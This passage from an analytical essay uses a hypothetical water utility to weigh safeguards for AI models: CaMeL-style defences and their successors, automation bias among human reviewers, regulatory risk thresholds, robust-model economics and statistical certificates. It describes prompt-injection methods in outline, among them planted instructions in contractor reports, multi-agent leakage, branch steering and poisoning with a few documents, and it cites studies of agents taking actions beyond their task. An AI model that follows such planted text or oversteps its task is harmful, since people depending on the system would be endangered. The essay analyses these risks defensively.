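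In tests on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so models that plan better seem to lose less performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much worse result for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material with planted instructions. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack. SecureClaw, the rival system introduced in the paper, completed 59. Both comparisons come from interested parties. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have hurt its performance, and one member of Peters-Gill's team had helped create CaMeL.

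Standard benchmarks may also overstate how well such defences perform. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change as the agent works. Most still completed over half the AgentDojo tasks under attack, but those running on GPT-4o completed far fewer of the new tasks than the undefended model did. The utility's task is nearly the same every day, so its loss of completed tasks would probably be at the low end of these figures.

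### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first looked up job applicants in a database, the second summarised the results, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent as part of its orders, so the agent trusted it and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen at the utility if an agent that reads reports sent its summary to an agent that plans the pumping.

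The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, which lowers the score on AssetOpsBench by an additional 3.2 points. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks weren't especially strong, as GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

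Nikolaou and colleagues added a check before the program runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a diagram of every path it could take. A model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. The utility's rule might be that no path reaches a pump command before the engineer has approved it. If the tool finds a path that does, it returns that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The check can prove that the program includes an approval step, but not that the engineer will pay attention to the request.

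### Multiplying the safeguards

Suppose the utility receives 100 hostile reports a year and 1% of them fool the model into proposing a dangerous setting. A fixed limiter misses 1 dangerous setting in 1,000, and the duty engineer misses 1 in 10. All these numbers are invented. If the failures are independent, the expected number of dangerous settings that reach the pumps each year is

100 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

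or one every 10,000 years. That sounds like an excellent water supply.

Now suppose the attacker chooses harmful settings that lie inside the limits. The limiter lets all of them through, as it should, and the calculation becomes

100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1,

or one every ten years. The risk has risen a thousandfold without anything breaking. The figure of 1 in 1,000 described accidents, such as a software fault that lets an out-of-range number slip past, and the attacker doesn't need an accident.

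It is hard to set limits that exclude every harmful setting, because the pumps may need to run at full speed during a fire and very slowly during repairs. Full speed at three in the morning, when almost nobody is using water, could burst an old main. Two stations might each be able to slow down safely alone, but leave the hospital without pressure if they slow down together.

The utility can recover some of the limiter's value by making the limits depend on conditions. The maximum speed could vary with the hour and demand, a joint limit could cover neighbouring stations, and the software could reject any slowdown while pressure at the hospital is already low. Each rule removes some of the attacker's options and leaves fewer attacks for the engineer to catch. It also makes the limiter more complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes.

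The attacker can also raise the 1% by resending a report that worked. If all 100 reports fooled the model and the engineer still missed 1 in 10, ten dangerous settings a year would get through. A real engineer would presumably become suspicious after catching the first few, which is another reason not to treat these failures as independent. The calculation is more useful for identifying which safeguard the utility relies on, which against a competent attacker is the engineer, than for predicting how often an attack will succeed.

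### When there is nothing to check the model against

A limiter works on pumps because software can compare a pump's speed with a fixed limit. No such limit can show whether a model is right when it detects nobody crossing a road. A car can carry a second kind of sensor, such as radar, to check the model's output, but a model that detects tumours in X-ray images may have no equivalent check.

The utility faces a smaller version of this problem. A temperature sensor can confirm a report of an overheating bearing, but if a report mentions a hairline crack that only the contractor has seen, the utility must either believe the report or send someone else to look.

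*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for the office tasks in AgentDojo. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31 of 109 tasks at the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

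As promised, attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could fool the quarantined model about what was on the screen, so that the program took a harmful branch that the planner had written for innocent reasons. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen image with the web page's underlying code and asking other models for a second opinion, but attacks got past both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also found that trusted planning alone does not prevent branch steering, and introduced COBRA, a system that constrains the branches themselves.

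### Safeguards that fail together

The failed second opinion is an example of a shared cause of failure. Two models from different companies may fail on the same attacks because they learned from much of the same material, and Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several model families. If each model misses 1 attack in 100, the pair might miss anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and only testing them together would show the actual rate.

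Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to AI. The limiter and the shutdown switch may rely on the same pressure sensor. One stolen password may let a thief both approve proposals and edit the limits.

At the utility, the most likely shared cause is the engineer's screen. If it shows the model's summary of each report, a planted sentence can supply both the dangerous setting and a convincing reason to approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, in which a reviewer sees a harmless-looking summary. Software that doesn't use the model should therefore show the engineer the contractor's original text beside live pressure readings.

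### People who approve by habit

Even with a good screen, an engineer who has approved hundreds of sensible proposals may stop reading them carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

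| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these images wrong. If the utility's engineer did equally badly, the 0.1 dangerous settings a year in the invented example would become about 0.5. The comparison is loose, because the AI was simulated and a mammogram can be ambiguous in a way a pump speed usually isn't. A real product would also probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. That could make its errors harder to catch, because an engineer who sees one bad proposal a year has little reason to expect one on any given day.

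Training people about AI does not seem to stop them from following its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those offered deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. Because every group had access to AI, the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

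People also approve actions that they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action individually allowed 96 of 238 such oversteps, or 40.3%. Nearly everyone allowed one of the seven, a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Without that call, the share falls to about 32%, still three times the miss rate in the utility's invented example.

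Outside the laboratory, some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the action would do.

Sending the engineer fewer proposals might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one which refers five, because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving actions without properly checking them. Yan's results suggest that this measure shouldn't be relied on alone. Another group of participants wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but they approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Perhaps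 having written the rules made them feel safe. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about an engineer at the end of a night shift.

Better information can make reviewers more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which half of the 72 doctors saw a reminder of ChatGPT's measured accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. However, the traffic light used ratings from three other language models, and nobody in the trial was trying to fool them. An attacker who could turn the light green would have made the engineer less careful. The utility could base its own warning light on something a report can't change, such as how far the proposed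 setting differs from the usual one for that hour.

The utility can also measure how often its engineers miss dangerous proposals. Airports test their baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. Similarly, the utility could add a few dangerous proposals to the queue each month, with a downstream block to keep them from reaching a pump. If the engineers approve 15 out of 50, the miss rate in the calculation should be 0.3, and the utility needs either tighter limits or a different way of reviewing proposals.

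## Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable

In the invented example, a competent attacker could still get a dangerous setting past the utility's limiter and its duty engineer about once every ten years. Whether that is good enough depends on who might be hurt, how useful the model is and what a better safeguard would cost, so the engineers can't simply calculate the answer. Regulators of aircraft, factories and chemical plants have faced similar decisions for decades and have developed several ways of making them.

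### A fixed probability

Aviation has the best-known numbers for acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises makers of large aircraft that failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
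| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the last figure comes from. The goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. The figure therefore depends on a rough count of these failures.

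The FAA treats these numbers as an aid to engineering judgement, and meeting them is not always enough. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, would be catastrophic. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical failure limits for protective devices at four safety integrity levels. A device that acts only when needed, such as the utility's pressure switch, must fail less than once in 10 demands at level 1, once in 100 at level 2, once in 1,000 at level 3 and once in 10,000 at level 4. The utility's hypothetical limiter, which misses exactly 1 dangerous setting in 1,000, would reach level 2 and just miss level 3. These rates describe random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard calls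 for stricter development methods at the higher levels. When a model follows a planted sentence, the failure isn't random, and careful development hasn't removed the flaw that causes it.

Proposals to certify AI models against a fixed threshold are attractive partly because every manufacturer would work to the same target. The regulator sets the threshold, the manufacturer calculates whether its design meets it, and passengers bear the harm if either makes a mistake.

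### As low as reasonably practicable

UK law puts more of the decision on the organisation that creates the risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, it must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had defined that phrase in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. The organisation weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a safeguard only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The UK's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples in its guide for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

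This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, because a safeguard may be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. Inspectors usually compare the safeguards with established good practice. If a technology is too new to have any of its own, HSE expects the organisation to follow whatever good practice applies and then consider what else it could do. This probably applies to the utility's model. A pressure limit that takes a few lines of code would be hard to refuse on grounds of cost, but sending a second inspector to check every report might be grossly disproportionate, at least for small changes.

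HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also gives rough numerical limits. HSE considers a yearly risk of death generally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable if the organisation has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year.

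These limits came from political decisions as well as engineering. HSE based the 50-death criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there "just tolerable" after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. HSE first published guidelines on tolerable risk because Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

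HSE doesn't apply the limits rigidly. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm action because some of the deaths happened after landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

At the utility, the result depends heavily on whose risk is counted. Suppose 0.1 dangerous settings reach the pumps each year and 1 in 100 of them kills somebody. That makes 0.001 deaths a year. In a town of 50,000 people, the average annual risk per person is 1 in 50 million, far below the level that would concern HSE. But suppose the only people likely to die are 20 hospital patients on dialysis, which needs a steady supply of water. Each of them faces an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, which is tolerable only if the utility has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. If the engineer misses half the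 dangerous proposals instead of 1 in 10, each patient's risk rises to 1 in 4,000, which is over the limit.

The utility decides first, but it must be able to justify its decision to HSE's inspectors and possibly a court. The patients bear the risk and will probably never hear about the calculation.

### Comparison with the old system

A new system might also seem acceptable if it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The FAA had a similar aim when it introduced numerical probabilities in 1982. Aircraft were gaining more safety-critical systems, and the agency wanted to ensure that the additions would not make catastrophic accidents more likely.

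Before the utility had a model, a clerk read the contractors' reports. If the clerk misread 1 report in 200 and the model misreads 1 in 1,000, the model looks five times safer. However, this comparison covers only honest reports. A dishonest contractor might have fooled the clerk too, but the utility has no record of how often that happened. The clerk might also have phoned to question an unusual request, such as running at full speed at three in the morning.

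The organisation that wants the new system often chooses what to compare it with, so it can make the system look better by picking a weak alternative. The utility could compare its model with an overworked clerk or with a well-rested one who has software to flag unusual requests. An overall improvement may also move the risk to different people. If there are fewer burst mains but the hospital is more likely to lose pressure, most of the town benefits while the patients face more risk.

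### Acceptance by an official or a company

Some systems have no numerical limit on risk, and a named person accepts the remaining risk. In US federal agencies, a senior "authorizing official" must accept it before an information system goes into use. A private company may have a "risk appetite", a statement of how much risk its board is willing to take to achieve the company's aims. The EU AI Act also leaves room for judgement, because it requires that the remaining risk of high-risk systems be "judged to be acceptable".

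A named official can weigh factors that don't fit into a formula, and everyone knows whom to blame. But a company's risk appetite mostly reflects what the company could lose, which may be much less than what its customers could lose. For example, *Cyberattack causes a flight delay?* (Starks, 2026) reports that under a new US rule, airlines no longer have to give passengers meal and hotel vouchers when a cyberattack disrupts their flights, provided the airline has complied with cybersecurity regulations. An airline's board could now reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of disruption, because passengers would pay more of the resulting costs.

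| Method | Who decides | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | The regulator sets the limit and checks the maker's evidence | Passengers, crew and people on the ground |
| Reasonably practicable | The operator, subject to inspectors and courts | Workers and the public |
| Comparison with the old system | Often the organisation that wants the new one | Anyone the new system harms and the old one would not have |
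| Named official or risk appetite | One official or a company's board | Often customers, patients or neighbours |

### How attackers upset the estimate

Most decisions about acceptable risk need an estimate of how often something will go wrong. Engineers can usually get one from past failures, since a bearing wears out at much the same rate in a hospital as in an office. An attacker, however, would choose the hospital. The number of attacks depends on what attackers stand to gain and how much money and effort an attack takes, and both can change while the equipment stays the same. An average hourly rate is also less informative when attackers can choose to act at the time when a failure would do the most harm.

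The FAA has run into this problem. Its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, calls the agency's existing regulations, including the source of the one-in-a-billion limit, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the security weaknesses of connected aircraft. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has set special security conditions for individual aircraft designs. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* (2026) describes a set that took effect in June 2026. Under the proposed rule, manufacturers would assess how likely attackers are to exploit each weakness and reduce the risk "as necessary", and the FAA's Administrator would decide whether they had done enough. So aviation relies on an official's judgement for attacks, even though it has the most precise limits of any industry for accidents.

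Events in autumn 2026 showed how quickly an estimate can go out of date. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that attackers had combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a database weakness within 90 minutes.

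Companies in Japan reported fewer than 200 data breaches a month to the country's privacy regulator from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026). *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (Xinhua, 2026) gives a total of 303 for September. The daily rate in October was therefore about five times the rate in September and at least eight times the rate from April to June.

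The number of separate attacks may have risen less than that, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to report a breach. The reports also concern stolen data, not damaged equipment, and the evidence that AI caused the rise is mostly circumstantial. The attackers used AI against ordinary software, not against AI models, and the British officials said standard precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks they had seen. But the figures show that the frequency of attacks can multiply within months without any new type of attack.

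If hostile reports to the utility rose from 100 to 800 a year, 0.8 dangerous settings a year would reach the pumps. The dialysis patients' risk would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,500, well over HSE's limit, even though the model, the limiter and the engineer would work as well as before. The utility shouldn't assume that attackers will still prefer customer records to pumps. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

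The "reasonably practicable" test can adapt to such changes. HSE expects stronger safeguards when there is sound evidence that a risk is greater than people had thought, so a precaution that was grossly disproportionate in June could be compulsory by October. But somebody has to notice the change and redo the calculation, and a certificate issued in June would still be based on the old one.

### One attack, many copies

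Suppose 100 utilities buy the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills one person. If the accidents are independent, there will be about one death every ten years across all the utilities, and two on the same day would be extremely unlikely.

Now suppose the danger is a planted sentence that works on every copy of the model, and somebody who finds it sends it to all 100 utilities. The chance for each utility is still 1 in 1,000, and the average number of deaths per year is the same. But all 100 deaths now happen in a single attack, with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. That is five times the frequency HSE would tolerate for an accident killing 50 people or more.

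The utilities would have different limits and engineers, so the attack would probably not succeed everywhere. HSE also wrote its criterion for a single industrial activity, such as a chemical site or a long pipeline, and warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam. Each utility can therefore correctly report that its own risk is low, and nobody has to add up the risks of all 100. The more utilities buy the model, the more an attacker has to gain from finding such a sentence.

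The aviation rule about single failures is more useful against an attacker than the one-in-a-billion figure because it doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks happen. The utility's engineers would assume that the model has been fooled and count everything the same attack could defeat as part of that one failure. If the engineer relies on the model's summary of a report, the model and the engineer count as one safeguard, and something else must prevent the disaster. A supplier could apply the same rule to all 100 utilities by asking what would happen if every copy of the model failed on the same night.

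### When is a robust model worth the cost?

Companies often treat security as a matter of cost, and a simple formula can show when that approach works. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily subvert. Such models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The paper, written by a team from two security and consulting firms and Syracuse University, recommends that most companies don't build them.

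Their formula uses five quantities:

- A is the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of a successful attack.

They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. Its average cost per input is then

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p.

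The first part is the cost of ordinary errors and the second is the cost of attacks. The robust model makes more ordinary errors but stops most attacks, so its cost is

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model is still worth using, leaving aside the cost of training it:

z = p·c_a·A / (c_n(1 − p) + p·c_a).

The simplified equation printed in the paper leaves out a z, but this result follows from the original one.

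If a model is 95% accurate, attacks make up 1% of inputs, and costs are equal, a robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. It could therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which is why Raff and colleagues advise most companies against using one.

At the utility, an ordinary error might waste $100 of electricity, while a successful attack might burst a main and do $100,000 of damage. With c_a a thousand times c_n, z rises to about 0.86, so a robust model could get only 9% of ordinary reports right and still break even. Nobody would use such a model, but at these costs a loss of accuracy is no longer much of an argument against robustness. If the robust model were ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary reports, the cost per 1,000 reports would still fall from about $1 million to $165,000.

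The following table gives the break-even accuracy loss, in percentage points, for other values, again with A at 95%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 100 times as much | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 48 | 86 | 95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 86 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000095 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 8.6 |

When attacks are rare, whether a robust model is justified depends almost entirely on the share of inputs that are attacks, p, multiplied by how much more damage an attack does than an ordinary error. Even a very rare attack can justify a robust model if it does enough damage. The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of p. If 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack and each attack does a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary error, an eightfold rise in attacks moves the break-even point from 8.6 to 42 points.

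Training is a separate expense. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a conventional model costs up to $100,000 and that a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. At that rate, making a $100,000 model robust would cost $10 million or more. A single water utility could hardly justify that, but a developer that sells to hundreds of utilities might.

### Where the case against robustness weakens

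Raff and colleagues know that unequal costs change the answer. Their main argument is that p is very small for most companies, because attackers usually have an easier way to get what they want. For example, it is easier to falsify a cancer diagnosis by altering the patient's record than by making subtle changes to a scan. They examined eight well-documented or widely cited cases and found that robust training was most useful when attackers had already stolen data or could take apart a copy of the model. In most of the other cases, changing the surrounding system would have helped more. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million by fraud. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and given them cryptographic keys.

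The paper makes exceptions for governments, which face hostile states with enormous resources, and for banks, which offer criminals a large reward. It also makes one for companies that supply models to many customers, since an attacker could reach them all through one supplier. A publicly owned water utility is part of government, and its developer may well supply other utilities, so by the paper's criteria the utility should take robustness seriously. The paper leaves out hospitals because criminals currently make more money by locking hospitals' computers and demanding a ransom, though this could change.

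The argument that attackers have easier methods is also weaker for language models. Raff and colleagues mostly discuss classifiers, which attackers often have to study closely before they can fool them, whereas an attacker can try prompt injection by typing a sentence into a report. Raff and colleagues also consider poisoning unrealistic, partly because an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. But in the 2025 experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a large model, which suggests that the effort may be small. Raff and colleagues first posted their paper in 2023 and published it in October 2025, so it could not account for the rise in attacks in autumn 2026.

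Other assumptions make robust models look better than they are. In the paper's text, every attack on a robust model fails, while the formula assumes that attacks succeed at the model's ordinary error rate, which is 15% for a model with 85% accuracy. Both are optimistic, given how often adaptive attacks beat the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The formula also counts each attack separately. If a robust model stops 95 attempts out of 100, the formula counts 95 disasters prevented, but an attacker who wants to burst one main will keep trying, so the model may only have delayed the damage.

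The biggest problem for critical uses is deciding what to include in c_a, the cost of an attack. Raff and colleagues write for companies, and a company will count its own losses. If the utility counts only repairs and compensation, an attack might cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error. If it also counts the deaths of dialysis patients, the ratio might be 100,000. If one input in a million is an attack, the higher ratio raises the break-even accuracy loss from about 0.1 percentage points to 8.6. The formula doesn't determine which ratio is right, and the utility has a financial reason to choose the lower one.

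Still, their advice to improve the whole system before paying for a robust model is sound, even for the utility. They recommend fixed rules outside the model, barriers that make attacks harder to attempt, and random checks of the model's output, which also help to estimate p. A limiter instead reduces the damage a successful attack can do. If it cut that damage from 1,000 times that of an ordinary error to 10 times, the break-even accuracy loss would fall from 86 points to about 9, with attacks still at 1% of inputs. Such a limiter costs far less than $10 million. But a hospital can't use one with a model that looks for tumours when it has no other way to check the answer, so the model itself has to be much harder to fool.

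## Statistical and mathematical certificates for a model

If no limiter can check a model's output, the evidence that the model is safe has to come from the model itself. A developer can test it on enough inputs to put a statistical upper bound on its failure rate, or prove that small changes to an input can't alter its answer. Researchers call both results certificates, although neither requires an outside body.

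### A limit set in public, then a test

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose numerical risk limits for AI like those used in aviation. They object that laws such as the EU AI Act require risk to be acceptable without setting a number or a method of measuring it. Under their procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the model must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the model passes only if the test's upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit.

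The separation is the best part of the proposal. A water utility couldn't pick whichever threshold its model happened to meet, and people who disagreed with the threshold would know whom to argue with. The test also needs no access to the model's inner workings, so an independent laboratory could repeat it after every update.

### How the sampling works

The test uses a method called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*. For a single photograph it works as follows:

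1. A program makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the photograph, each with small random changes to the pixels.
2. The model gives every possible label a confidence score for each copy. RoMA records the highest score that any wrong label received.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, RoMA rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and checks again. If they still don't fit, it stops without a result.
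4. RoMA uses the average and spread of the scores to calculate how much of the bell curve lies above a chosen threshold. This is its estimate of how often a random change would produce a confident wrong answer.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong-label scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Roughly 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the photograph scored about 96%.

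*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole category, such as photographs of aeroplanes. The program draws a sample of photographs, runs RoMA on those the model classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then calculates a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

Counting only the photographs a model classifies correctly leaves out many of its failures. The model in the gRoMA experiment had an accuracy of 93.7%, so it misclassified about 1 in 16 unaltered photographs, and none of those mistakes lowered its score. Similarly, if a braking system failed to detect a pedestrian in a clear photograph, that mistake wouldn't count against its certificate.

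### What the bell curve is for

Confident errors are usually too rare to count, so Levy and Katz need the bell curve to estimate their frequency, much as a hydrologist estimates a thousand-year flood from a century of records. With 1,000 copies of a photograph, the most extreme score will typically be a little over three standard deviations above the average, while a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations above it. There are no data in between, so the test in step 3 can't check whether the curve still fits there. Small errors in the estimated spread also matter a great deal that far from the average. If the true spread is 10% wider than the estimate, a supposed one-in-a-billion failure will happen about 25 times as often.

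The scores often don't fit a normal curve even where there are data. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

Levy and Perl point to a validation study in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer. That study, by Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an algorithm that calculates the exact failure rate by dividing up the whole range of inputs. The algorithm finished within 24 hours on only six networks, all small and artificial, with failure rates between 10.6% and 95.35%. It ran out of time on every network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, although Levy and Perl cite those networks as an example where exact calculation is possible.

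RoMA's largest error on the six networks was one percentage point. That is good accuracy for a common event, but it is ten million times as large as one in a billion, and an error that size is too large for estimating probabilities that small.

The published gRoMA results have a similar problem. With 100 photographs per category, scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The reported chance of a larger error was below 0.16% in every category, but this figure also relies on the bell-curve assumption. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires firm limits on how far the scores can vary, and gRoMA used five standard deviations either side of the average. If we assume only that scores lie between 0 and 1, the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the true average is more than five points lower.

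### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system whose camera has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among failures caused by glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each cause by how often a car meets it. For example, if glare is present 1% of the time, a failure rate of 30 in a billion during glare uses up 0.3 of the allowed one in a billion.

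They don't report a measured failure rate, name a model or say how many photographs they tested. They describe the example as a proof of concept and leave the test of a real system to future work. So when they conclude that the procedure produces "a concrete, auditable certificate" for a braking system, they are describing what it would do if someone carried it out.

The certificate wouldn't cover attacks. Levy and Perl say that RoMA measures internal failures and doesn't address "malicious cybersecurity exploits". If one random change in a billion makes the model fail, dust and scratches may never produce that change in the life of the car, but an attacker with a copy of the model can use a program to calculate which pixels to alter. An attacker can also invalidate the weighting by shining a lamp at the lens. Glare is then constant, and the failure rate from glare rises from 0.3 to 30 in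 a billion even if the lamp's glare is no worse than the sun's.

For the water utility, such a certificate could say something about smudged photographs of gauges. It would say nothing about a planted sentence.

### How many trials does one in a billion take?

Levy and Perl write that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need to certify a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They don't give the number, which is enormous.

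The cheapest possible evidence is a run of trials with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 99% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 1%, so

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

For one in a billion, n is about 4.6 billion.

Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the true rate exceeds the measured one by t or more at no more than e^(−2nt²). Even if the developer sees no failures, t can't be larger than one in a billion, which gives

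n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²),

or about 2.3 × 10^18.

| Failure rate to be shown, at 99% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | About 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | About 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 46,000 | About 230 million |
| 1 in a million | About 4.6 million | About 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 × 10^18 |

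A computer that tested 1,000 photographs a second would need 53 days to test the 4.6 billion photographs, and 73 million years to test the larger number. Levy and Perl warn that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and may force developers to abandon models that are safe enough; at this threshold, developers would have to abandon all such models.

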